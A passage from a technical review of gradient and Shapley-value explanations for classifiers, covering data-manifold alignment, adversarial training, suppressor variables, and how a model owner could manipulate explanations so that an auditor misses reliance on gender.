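times its starting value. For η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, both ordinary settings, it takes about 200,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). On MNIST's 60,000 images in batches of 128, that is about 430 passes through the data. A run of 50 passes shrinks the normal part by only 11 per cent, and a 40-fold reduction would take nearly 1,600 passes. Momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, typically speeds this up about tenfold.

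### Data that are curved or only nearly flat

Training leaves the normal weights unchanged only if the data are exactly flat. The points of a circle span the whole plane, so gradient descent can change the weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data as an open problem. Their result could still be a reasonable approximation for some images, because relatively few directions contain most of the variation. They report that 95 per cent of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10.

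The weights change slowly in directions where the data vary little. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. The curvature of the loss with respect to a weight is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that weight's direction. The learning rate has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes it too small for the others. If the standard deviation of the data is a hundred times smaller in a normal direction than along the surface, the weights in that direction need about 10,000 times as many steps.

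Haldar and colleagues study low-variance directions that help separate the classes. In their example, wing length distinguishes most birds from insects, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes these animals, although it varies much less than wing length. In a two-dimensional illustration, a neural network classified all training and test points correctly after 100 passes, but its decision boundary was still moving away from the data long afterwards. Longer training and second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature of the loss, both made networks more robust. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations inside the network, reduced the benefit.

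Gradient descent also takes a long time to reach the small normal weights that He, Tsai and Ward found best for noisy data. In a linear model with squared loss, noise of standard deviation σ unrelated to the labels acts on the normal weights like weight decay with λ = σ². For σ = 0.01, λ is 0.0001, a fifth of its value in the example above. At the same learning rate, shrinking the normal weights by a factor of e would take about a million steps.

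Recent theory also suggests that training acts mainly on a few directions when the data don't lie exactly in a subspace. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, study the derivative of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights of two-layer networks. Two terms dominate this derivative, and each changes the weights along a single direction. One direction depends on the bulk of the data and the network's current errors, and the other is a direction in which the data vary unusually strongly. Weight decay, input noise and penalties on the network's derivatives change the balance between the two terms.

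### Alignment during training

Bordt and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies along the data in trained networks. They used their 32 × 32 images of digits, each generated from ten numbers, for which the tangent spaces are known exactly. The classifier was a small convolutional network with a test accuracy above 99 per cent. For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially, limiting the length of the change to each image to 1, 4 or 8.

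| Vector | Fraction in tangent space | Share of squared length in tangent space | Length of normal part relative to tangential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% | 10 |
| Gradient of ordinary network | 0.31 | 10% | 3.1 |
| Input × gradient of ordinary network | 0.40 | 16% | 2.3 |
| Gradient of adversarially trained network | 0.68 | 46% | 1.1 |

The ordinary network's gradient is much better aligned with the data than a random vector, but its normal part is still three times as long as its tangential part. In the adversarially trained network, the two parts are about equally long. Adversarial training also improved alignment on the other datasets where Bordt and colleagues tried it.

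These fractions suggest how much an explanation depends on the random starting weights. Suppose two networks learn the same tangential part but have unrelated normal parts of the same length. The normal parts are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of the two gradients is about the square of the fraction in tangent space. That would be 0.10 for two ordinary networks and 0.46 for two adversarially trained ones. An honest developer who retrained the ordinary network could therefore get an almost unrelated explanation for the same predictions.

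At the start of training, the tangential fraction of the gradient was no better than chance. It rose quickly during the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided the decline. The early rise fits the theory for flat data, since the first steps add tangential components to random weights. The later decline does not follow from the theory. If the normal part stayed fixed, the fraction could fall only if the tangential part shrank. But the digits lie on a curved surface and the network was trained with Adam, so the normal part could also have grown.

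Bordt and colleagues showed that a network can learn some of the data's geometry even from random labels. They switched off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and made 3,000 passes through the data so that the network could memorise the labels.

### Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment

A classifier can predict well even when its gradient is mostly normal to the data, as the test accuracy above 99 per cent shows. Bordt and colleagues prove that even perfect predictions don't guarantee alignment. For any number of features above one, there are data and a classifier with no test errors whose gradient is tangent to the data at more than 49 per cent of points and perpendicular to them at more than 49 per cent. The classifier is also a maximum-margin one, meaning it separates the two classes as widely as its type of network allows.

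With two features, the data lie on the outline of a square with slightly rounded corners. The first feature, x₁, runs from −½ to ½, and its sign is the label. A narrow gap around x₁ = 0 separates the two classes. The maximum-margin classifier uses only x₁, so its gradient is horizontal at every data point. The gradient is therefore tangent to the data on the square's two horizontal sides and perpendicular to the data on its two vertical sides. With more features, the data lie on a closed curve that runs parallel to the x₁ axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half.

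The proof uses earlier results on how infinitely wide two-layer networks train, and Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a finite one. The normal gradient in this example points along the one feature that determines the label, and isn't left over from the starting weights. A large normal part can therefore be an accident of training or a sensible way to use a feature, and the fraction of the gradient in tangent space doesn't distinguish the two.

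### Robustness in normal directions

Adversarial training uses no information about the tangent space, so it isn't obvious why it should align the gradient with the data. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the alignment through off-manifold robustness, meaning that moving an input in normal directions changes the output relatively little.

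Let u be Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ for every feature. By a first-order Taylor expansion, it changes the output by about ∇g(x) · u. As in the noise test for manipulation, the square of this change is on average σ²‖∇g‖². If we keep only the normal part of the noise, (1 − P)u, the average is σ²‖(1 − P)∇g‖². As σ approaches zero, the ratio of the two mean squared changes therefore approaches

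‖(1 − P)∇g‖² / ‖∇g‖² = 1 − (fraction in tangent space)²

The classifier is robust off the data manifold, relative to its overall sensitivity, exactly when this ratio is small, which is also when the gradient is nearly tangential to the manifold. For larger noise, the equivalence also depends on the manifold's curvature.

On the digits, the ratio is 0.90 for the ordinary network and 0.54 for the adversarially trained one. More than half of the adversarially trained network's response to noise still comes from normal directions, because there are 1,014 of them and only ten tangential ones. For that network, the mean squared response to noise in a typical tangential direction is 87 times as large as in a typical normal direction, compared with 11 times for the ordinary network.

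The equivalence restates what alignment means, so it doesn't explain why training produces it. For that, Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The tangential and normal parts are perpendicular, so the training objective splits into

loss + λ‖P∇g‖² + λ‖(1 − P)∇g‖²

The classifier needs some tangential slope to give different outputs for different images, so reducing the second term eventually increases the loss. Reducing the third term doesn't increase the loss, because the normal part doesn't affect any output on the data. A penalty that treats all directions equally therefore removes mostly the normal part. This argument assumes that training can change the two parts independently. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks.

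For the bank's linear logit, we can calculate the effect exactly. The gradient is the weight vector, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay. Suppose that the bank fits the original scores by least squares, with income and tax measured from their averages. Half the applicants are men, gender and income are independent, and income has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best-fitting weights are then:

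| Penalty λ | Weight on gender | Change in logit per unit of income, including tax | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.100 | Unchanged from the start |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0 |

Any positive penalty sets the normal part to zero at the optimum, although gradient descent may take a long time to reach it. A stronger penalty also reduces the effect of income, because income varies less than gender and contributes less to the fit. At λ = 1, the model barely uses income, and its scores are far from the original ones.

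Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier has tangential gradients. This is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. To define it away from the data, they assume slightly noisy images. If all the classes lie on the same flat surface with the same Gaussian noise, the score of every class (the gradient of its log-density) contains the same pull back towards the surface. The gradient of a class's log-probability depends only on differences between these scores, so the pull cancels out. If the classes lie on separate surfaces, as the experiments of Brown and colleagues suggest, the pulls differ and don't have to cancel. (Srinivas and colleagues make the stronger claim that these gradients lie along a signal manifold, which contains only the parts of the image that are informative about the label.)

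### Too little and too much robustness

To test these ideas on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with different methods and strengths of regularisation. The methods included a penalty on the gradient, training on noisy images and adversarial training. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image with an autoencoder. Then they moved the images by a fixed distance in random tangential or normal directions and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Three regimes appeared with each method:

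- **Weak robustness.** With little or no regularisation, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to normal changes than to tangential ones.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** As regularisation increased, sensitivity to normal changes fell, while sensitivity to tangential changes stayed roughly constant. The networks remained accurate, and their gradients looked most like the scores of a diffusion model.
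- **Excessive robustness.** With still more regularisation, sensitivity to tangential changes fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply at the same time, and the gradients looked less like the diffusion model's scores.

The first result is surprising because Bordt and colleagues found that ordinary gradients on CIFAR-10 are better aligned with the tangent space than chance, which implies that a small tangential change should affect the output more than a normal change of the same length. The changes in this experiment may have been too large for the first-order approximation to hold. The two experiments also used different autoencoders and different outputs (logits in one, probabilities in the other).

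The transition to the third regime fits the argument about the penalty. Removing the normal part barely affects classification, but once that part is small, further robustness requires reducing the tangential part, which the classifier needs. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that standard robustness benchmarks should distinguish between normal and tangential sensitivity, and that a network shouldn't be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

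Peng and colleagues (2025) trained for alignment directly. They fine-tuned a face classifier, FaceNet, with an extra term in the loss that rewards a high fraction in tangent space, using the decoder of Stable Diffusion to estimate the tangent spaces. They also tested how well an attacker could use each version to reconstruct faces that represent people in its private training data:

| Version | Fraction in tangent space | Test accuracy | Success rate of reconstruction |
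|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Accuracy fell steadily as alignment improved. Even in version C, only about 16 per cent of the gradient's squared length lay in the estimated tangent space. The trade-off was better on CIFAR-10, where moderate regularisation reduced sensitivity in normal directions without much loss of accuracy. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but errors in the estimated tangent space could contribute, because the extra term would then penalise slopes that the classifier needs.

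Another weakness of the extra term is that, to save computation, it measures the alignment of the sum of all the logits' gradients. Adding the same function to every logit changes this sum, so a network could improve the sum's alignment without changing any probability. The normal parts of the individual gradients can also cancel in the sum, even if each is large.

Moderate alignment also made private training data slightly easier to reconstruct. Version C was less vulnerable, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its lower accuracy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) suggests that adversarially robust networks leak more about their training data because their gradients concentrate on meaningful directions. A developer who trains a classifier on medical images or faces may therefore have to choose between cleaner explanations and better privacy.

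### What robust training protects against

An honest developer can use robust training to reduce the part of an explanation that depends on the random starting weights. Robust training can also help other methods. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images, because these networks' gradients tend to follow the data. However, robust training is slower, and the developer must choose the regularisation strength carefully. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that explicit penalties are also difficult to apply to large networks.

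A dishonest developer can skip robust training, or undo it afterwards by adding a steep slope in the normal direction, as the bank did with its multiple of 1,000. An auditor can't detect either from the model's accuracy on real data, and so has to test the model away from the data, for instance with the noise tests described earlier.

The owner of a model that passes such a test can still manipulate its explanations by turning the normal part of the gradient towards a target explanation without making that part longer. The adversarially trained digit network has a fraction in tangent space of 0.68, so the cosine similarity to a target that lies entirely in normal directions could still reach √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73. To keep the similarity below 0.3, the auditor would have to require a fraction above 0.95, far higher than any of the networks above achieved.

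Robust training also controls the classifier only near the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network reached this confidence. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, these inputs varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the real images of a class varied in about ten by the same measure. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, since the inputs started as noise with independent pixels and can retain much of its variation. But the experiment shows that the network confidently recognises objects in inputs that look like noise.

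Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a lower-dimensional set of inputs, but even the most robust network's set had far more dimensions than the set of real images. This matters for integrated gradients because its path from a black image to a photograph goes far beyond the small changes used in adversarial training. A nearly tangential gradient at the photograph doesn't guarantee that the classifier behaves sensibly along the rest of the path.

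## Whether explanations along the data are better explanations

Robust training moves a classifier's gradient towards the tangent space, and projection puts it entirely within that space. Both make an explanation depend less on the classifier's arbitrary behaviour off the data, but that doesn't show that the explanation is better. Bordt and colleagues think it usually is, and hypothesise that an attribution is "more structured and explanatory" when a larger fraction of it lies in the tangent space.

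Explanations along the data may be easier to understand because a small step in a tangent direction turns one realistic image into another, so a person can see what has changed. A step in a normal direction leads to an unnatural image, and people would have a hard time understanding what that direction means.

### Measuring alignment on images with known tangent spaces

Nobody knows the tangent spaces of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues built image datasets whose tangent spaces they could calculate. For one dataset, they generated 32 × 32 digits with the decoder of a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, so the decoder's derivatives give the digits' tangent spaces exactly. They labelled the digits with a second network, which matched the original labels on 96 per cent of MNIST's test images. They kept each digit with a probability equal to the square of this network's confidence,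 which removed many ambiguous shapes.

This doesn't work for photographs, because the best generators take almost as many input numbers as there are pixels, and every vector is tangential if d = D. Bordt and colleagues instead passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions with the original labels. The autoencoder's code had 144 numbers for CIFAR-10, 7,168 for chest X-rays and 6,272 for photographs of the retina. The measured fraction therefore depends partly on the code size they chose.

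They compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and input × gradient on six datasets: the digits at two sizes, a set of handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR-10, the X-rays and the retina photographs. The gradient was better aligned than a random vector on all six, and the other three methods usually improved on it. Input × gradient had the highest fraction on the small digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad on the handwritten characters and both medical datasets. (They report an improvement for every method on every dataset, but also write that SmoothGrad did not improve on the gradient for the small digits.)

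The comparison with chance is uncertain for the X-rays. Bordt and colleagues give the random baseline as 0.20, but a code of 7,168 numbers and images of 57,344 pixels give √(7168/57344), or about 0.35. The baseline would be 0.20 if each grey pixel were counted three times, once per colour channel.

Thirty students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning, then judged pairs of attributions without knowing what they were:

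| Question | Pair | Fractions in tangent space | Chose the less aligned | Chose the more aligned | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (CIFAR-10) | Gradient and input × gradient | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| Which is more structured? (digits) | Normal and tangential part of an attribution | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Which is more structured? (digits) | Two random attributions for the same image | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

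The students clearly preferred aligned attributions, but the study supports only half of the hypothesis. Two of the three questions were about structure, and the third was about the object in the picture. None tested whether an attribution helped the students understand or predict the classifier. The 300 answers about CIFAR-10 also came from only 15 pairs of pictures, so they carry less information than 300 independent comparisons would.

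The result of 580 to 0 is not surprising. For the digits, any tangential vector is a mixture of ten patterns, each showing how a digit changes when one of the decoder's inputs changes, so it looks structured whatever the classifier does.

### Structured pictures that don't depend on the classifier

A random tangent vector is aligned with the data but would fail the parameter randomisation test, which checks whether an explanation changes when a researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that alignment is at most a necessary condition for a good explanation.

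The plain gradient, the least aligned method, does better on the sanity checks than input × gradient and integrated gradients. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) summarises earlier experiments in which the plain gradient changed after researchers randomised the network or its training labels, while the other two stayed much the same.

Part of the alignment of input × gradient with the tangent space may come from multiplying by the image. Suppose a digit covers 150 of the 1,024 pixels, these are equally bright and the rest are zero, and small variations of the digit change only these 150 pixels. If the gradient were noise, its fraction in tangent space would be about √(10/1024), or 0.10. Multiplying it by the image removes the noise outside the digit and raises the fraction to about √(10/150), or 0.26, although the classifier has contributed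 nothing. For the trained network, the multiplication raised the fraction from 0.31 to 0.40. A fairer baseline for this method would be the image multiplied by noise.

A similar problem affects the remove-and-retrain benchmark. It deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new network on the remaining pixels and measures how far the accuracy falls. On the small digits, input × gradient did best of the four methods. But Bordt and colleagues got a better score by ranking pixels by how much of each pixel's unit vector lies in the tangent space. That ranking doesn't use the classifier, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that an explanation describes the classifier.

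Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain how an untrained network can produce a convincing picture. They study guided backpropagation, a common form of LRP and two related methods, all of which discard some negative terms during the backward pass. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and many random weight vectors, with all directions equally likely. For an image x, the active units are those whose weight vectors make an angle of less than 90 degrees with x. Guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of the active units that have a positive effect on the output. The components perpendicular to x cancel on average, so the sum points along x, and the explanation is approximately a copy of the image. The plain gradient also includes the active units with a negative effect, which cancel most of this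 copy and leave noise.

An explanation that resembles the image doesn't necessarily lie in the tangent space, but it can. If a picture x stays realistic when made slightly brighter or dimmer, x itself is a tangent direction. An explanation that copies the image would then lie entirely in the tangent space, giving it a fraction of 1.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with VGG16, these explanations resembled the input more closely when the weights were random than when they were trained. The methods do respond to some changes in the weights: deleting most of the weights in a layer removed much of the picture from the explanation. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest reading such a map as the part of the input that the network uses, rather than as a set of relevance scores. When they fed the maps back into a ResNet18, its original predictions were correct more often in cases where it made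 the same prediction from the map alone.

Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of similarity based on the activations of another image network, to compare gradients with the scores of a diffusion model. But those scores do not depend on the classifier. If matching them perfectly were the goal, every classifier of the same images should have the same explanation, even if one relied on the animal and another on the grass behind it.

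Even the claim that alignment is necessary is too strong. On the vertical sides of Bordt and colleagues' rounded square, the fraction of the gradient that lies along the data is 0, yet the gradient correctly identifies the one feature that separates the classes.

### Objects that don't matter for the label

Realistic images usually contain things that have nothing to do with their label. Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which parts of each image were irrelevant. Each image has one block containing a handwritten digit, which determines the label, and another containing a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the label. The two blocks are stacked in random order.

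The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the first result to feature leakage. When the digit is at the bottom of an image, the gradient also highlights the top, because other images in the dataset have their digit there. They prove that leakage occurs in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer trained on a simplified version of the dataset.

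They found a similar difference on ordinary image datasets with a test called DiffROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Keep only the top k per cent of each image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the result.
3. Do the same with the bottom k per cent, and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. The gradients of adversarially trained networks consistently gave positive differences, but those of ordinary networks did so only in some cases, such as when a simple network was trained on SVHN's house numbers. This supports robust training, but DiffROAR has the same limitation as remove-and-retrain, because it measures how well a new network can predict the label from the pixels.

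Bordt and colleagues cite BlockMNIST, where each image contains a digit and an irrelevant square, as a case where the tangent space would be a poor guide to which pixels matter. This seems to be the wrong example. If the square looks the same in every image, small moves along the data never change it, so it contributes no tangent directions. Projecting an explanation onto the tangent space would then remove the square's relevance and leave only the digit's. The tangent space would be a poor guide if the irrelevant object varied smoothly, for instance if the square came in different sizes.

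### The signal manifold

Srinivas and colleagues make a narrower claim that is meant to cover varying objects too. They divide an image into a signal, such as a bird, and a distractor, such as the background. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels such that the remaining pixels, the distractor, are statistically independent of the label. Under their Theorem 2, the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier are supposed to lie on the signal manifold, so every distractor pixel should have a gradient of zero.

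They acknowledge that some datasets don't allow a useful division. MNIST images contain only the digit, and in datasets with many varied classes the background often helps to predict the label.

One experiment used images with the letter A above or below an MNIST digit, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary ResNet18 reacted less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. But the letter was the same in every image, so noise on it moves the image off the data manifold as well as off the signal manifold. We can't tell from this experiment which of the two matters.

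Two pixels are enough to show that the theorem is false as stated. The first pixel is on an object and the second is on the wall behind it. The object's own shade s helps to predict the label, while the light in the room, b, does not. The light brightens both pixels:

x₁ = s + b  and  x₂ = b

Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let s be y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let b be an independent standard normal variable. The images (s, b) fill the whole plane, so there are no directions normal to the data.

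The best classifier subtracts the wall pixel from the object pixel to recover s. Its log-odds are 8(x₁ − x₂), so their gradient is (8, −8). The wall pixel gets as much weight as the object pixel, although on its own it predicts the label no better than chance. The object pixel alone gives 81 per cent accuracy, and both pixels give 98 per cent.

According to the definition, x₁ is the signal and x₂ is the distractor, because only x₁ depends on the label. The theorem therefore implies that the gradient for x₂ is zero, but it is actually −8.

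The proof starts from the formula

∇ log p(y = i | x) = ∇ log p(x | y = i) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) ∇ log p(x | y = j)

and looks only at the distractor pixels. It assumes that the entries of ∇ log p(x | y = i) for these pixels are the same for every class i. The probabilities add up to 1, so the two terms cancel. In the example, however, the entry for the wall pixel is

4(x₁ − x₂ − y) − x₂

which depends on y. The values for the two classes differ by 8, so they don't cancel.

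The definition only requires the distractor to be independent of the label on its own, but the proof requires it to be independent of the label given the signal pixels. Suppose the object pixel is 2. If the wall is at 0, then s = 2 and the label is almost certainly 1. If the wall is at 3, then s = −1 and the label is almost certainly −1. The wall is therefore informative about the label once we know the object pixel.

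The theorem is true under the stronger assumption, but we learn little from it. If the distractor pixels add no information about the class beyond what the signal pixels provide, the best classifier's output doesn't depend on them, so their gradient is zero. Photographs often violate this assumption because an object and its background share the same light and camera.

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that a linear model fitted by least squares gives zero weight to any feature that is uncorrelated with the label. This is false for the same two pixels, where the best weights are (0.8, −0.8), with a mean squared error of 0.20. Without the wall pixel, the lowest possible error is 0.56.

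They suggest that a definition based on subspaces instead of pixels might be more general, but this change alone wouldn't make the theorem hold. A change in the object's shade moves the image along (1, 0), and a change in the light moves it along (1, 1). For the classifier's output to stay the same when the light changes, its gradient must be perpendicular to (1, 1), so it points along (1, −1). The gradient would point along the signal direction (1, 0) only if the light moved the image perpendicular to that direction.

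The example also fits poorly with the original hypothesis. The gradient's fraction in tangent space is 1, the best possible value, yet half of its weight is on a pixel unrelated to the label. If we remove the noise from s, the images lie on the two parallel lines x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1. The classifier 8(x₁ − x₂) still separates the classes and its gradient is unchanged, but the gradient is perpendicular to both lines, so its fraction in tangent space drops from 1 to 0.

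### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like the wall pixel a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the label but improves predictions because it lets a model remove noise from other features. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of non-linear image classifiers, gives the example of parts of the background that capture the lighting.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about reading a linear model's weights as a map of brain activity. A sensor that records only background noise can have a large weight, because the model subtracts its signal from that of other sensors. This matters to a surgeon, who needs to know where a function originates when deciding where to remove brain tissue.

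Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods treat such a feature. In their model, x₁ is the label (1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s₁, and x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The weights of the Bayes-optimal classifier then have the ratio

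w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

How misleading the suppressor's weight is depends on the data. It is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's weight when the correlation is 0.8 and x₁ has three times as much noise as x₂, but a tenth as large when the correlation is 0.1 and the noise is equal.

The gradient, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy) all give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noises are correlated. Integrated gradients gives it a score of w₂(x₂ − x₂′), which is zero only if the baseline has the same value of x₂ as the input. In the lighting example, the baseline would have to be photographed under the same light as the input.

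Tests that delete features don't expose the problem. Replacing the wall pixel with its average value of zero lowers the classifier's accuracy from 98 to 81 per cent, so the test counts the pixel as important. In one sense it is, because the classifier uses it. But Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the label. Their definition comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a benchmark on which many popular methods did poorly.

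Whichever definition we prefer, someone who reads "important" as "related to the label" will draw false conclusions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which cannot affect the real outcome. Painting the wall would change the classifier's output but not the object. The same paper notes that a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other features. In a loan model, a large weight on gender could correct for how gender affects recorded income, so the weight alone wouldn't prove discrimination.

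Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

a = Cov(x, x) w

For a linear model, this gives the covariance of each feature with the model's output. With weights of (1, −1), the two pixels get (1.25, 0), so the wall pixel has no relevance. Wilming and colleagues found that the other methods that gave the suppressor zero relevance also use statistics of the data, including correlations between features.

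The same product appeared earlier as C∇g, which Kim, Chung and colleagues estimate from a cloud of nearby images. It was useful there because it removes the normal part of the gradient. When the data are linear and the cloud covers the whole dataset, it also removes suppressors, which projection can't do. In the wall pixel example, projection onto the whole plane leaves the gradient (8, −8) unchanged.

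For non-linear classifiers, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies a similar transformation to a linear approximation of the classifier around each input. The approximation can come from LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient. On *XAI-TRIS*, their method, PatternLocal, consistently outperformed the other methods they tested and gave less relevance to irrelevant features. They tuned the methods' settings extensively against known correct explanations, so the results may be less favourable where the correct explanation is unknown.

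The transformation can also produce the opposite error. Suppose a third pixel, elsewhere on the object, records s plus its own noise. The best classifier doesn't use this pixel, because x₁ − x₂ already gives s exactly. But the pixel's covariance with the classifier's output is 1.25, the same as for x₁, so the transformed explanation gives it as much relevance as x₁, which the classifier does use.

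## Whether an explanation should describe the whole function or only its values on the data

The gradient of the bank's manipulated model, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), is correct. If an applicant's income rose while their tax stayed the same, the logit would rise by 400.1 per unit of income. But the gradient is misleading if the sizes of its entries are read as how much each feature contributes to real decisions. Among real applicants, income and tax always change together and their effects almost cancel, so the decisions depend mainly on gender.

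Some researchers want an explanation to describe the whole function that the bank uses, including its outputs for applicants who could never exist. Others want the explanation to depend only on the function's values on the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

Most of this debate concerns Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the features. Let v(A) be the model's expected output when we know only the values of the features in A. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when we learn that feature's value, averaged over all orders of learning the features. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for one applicant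 and its average output.

To calculate v(A), we have to fill in the features we don't know. Interventional Shapley values take them from other people in the data, whatever the known features are, so one person's income can end up next to another person's tax. Observational Shapley values use only people who match the known features:

v(A) = E[g(X) | X_A = x_A]

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes on-manifold Shapley values, which evaluate the model only on realistic inputs, so two models that agree on the data get the same values.

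Suppose that half the applicants are men, gender and income are independent, and the average income is 0.3. For a man with an income of 0.5, the values for gender, income and tax are:

| Logit | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income | (0.9, 0.02, 0) | (0.9, 0.01, 0.01) |
| 0.9 × gender + 0.25 × tax | (0.9, 0, 0.02) | (0.9, 0.01, 0.01) |
| Manipulated model | (0.9, 80.02, −80) | (0.9, 0.01, 0.01) |

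Income and tax get equal observational values because we can work out either one from the other, so whichever we learn first gets all the credit. Unlike projection, this division doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

### The case for describing the whole function

A model returns a score for any input, and some inputs will contain errors. The manipulated model is extremely sensitive to errors in the recorded tax. The gradient and the interventional values show this sensitivity, but the observational values do not.

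Observational values also assign importance to features that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it is correlated with the features the model uses. Including it in the explanation also reduced the importance of the other features, although the model was the same.

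This can produce strange explanations. Suppose a different bank uses income alone as its score, and the average income is 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. A man and a woman who both earn 0.3 get the same score, which is also the average. The observational values for gender and income are (0.05, −0.05) for the man and (−0.05, 0.05) for the woman. According to these values, being a man raised his score and his income lowered it, although the bank did not use his gender.

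Interventional explanations may also be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested a variant that draws every unknown feature separately, which makes the inputs even less realistic, and reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest in the study. But a clear explanation can still mislead, as the bar chart for the manipulated model shows.

### The case for using only the data

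An explanation that uses a model's outputs away from the data depends partly on chance in training or on what the model's owner wants. Günther and colleagues prove a result of this kind for data on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ of a square. For a class of piecewise constant functions, the owner can produce the required interventional values by changing the function off the diagonal, so one can learn nothing further from these values about the predictions on the diagonal.

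Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem on US census records. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people, so they were nearly equivalent on the data. The interventional value of sex fell to zero, while the observational values stayed similar. Anyone who relied on the interventional value would have thought that the model had changed far more than it had.

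In another experiment, the correct explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, which normally all gave noisy readings of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features gave readings of the opposite number. A classifier learned to identify every outlier, so a correct explanation of an outlier should assign its five largest values to those five features. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing features from different data points created new outliers that distorted the values. Observational values failed much less often.

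However, observational values can describe the data instead of the model. If a classifier predicts the true probability of each label, v(A) is the probability of the label given the features in A, which does not depend on how the classifier computes its predictions. Frye and colleagues tested this on a random forest that used ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and measured how much accuracy each question added. The results matched the observational values of the original forest.

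### Estimation and compromises

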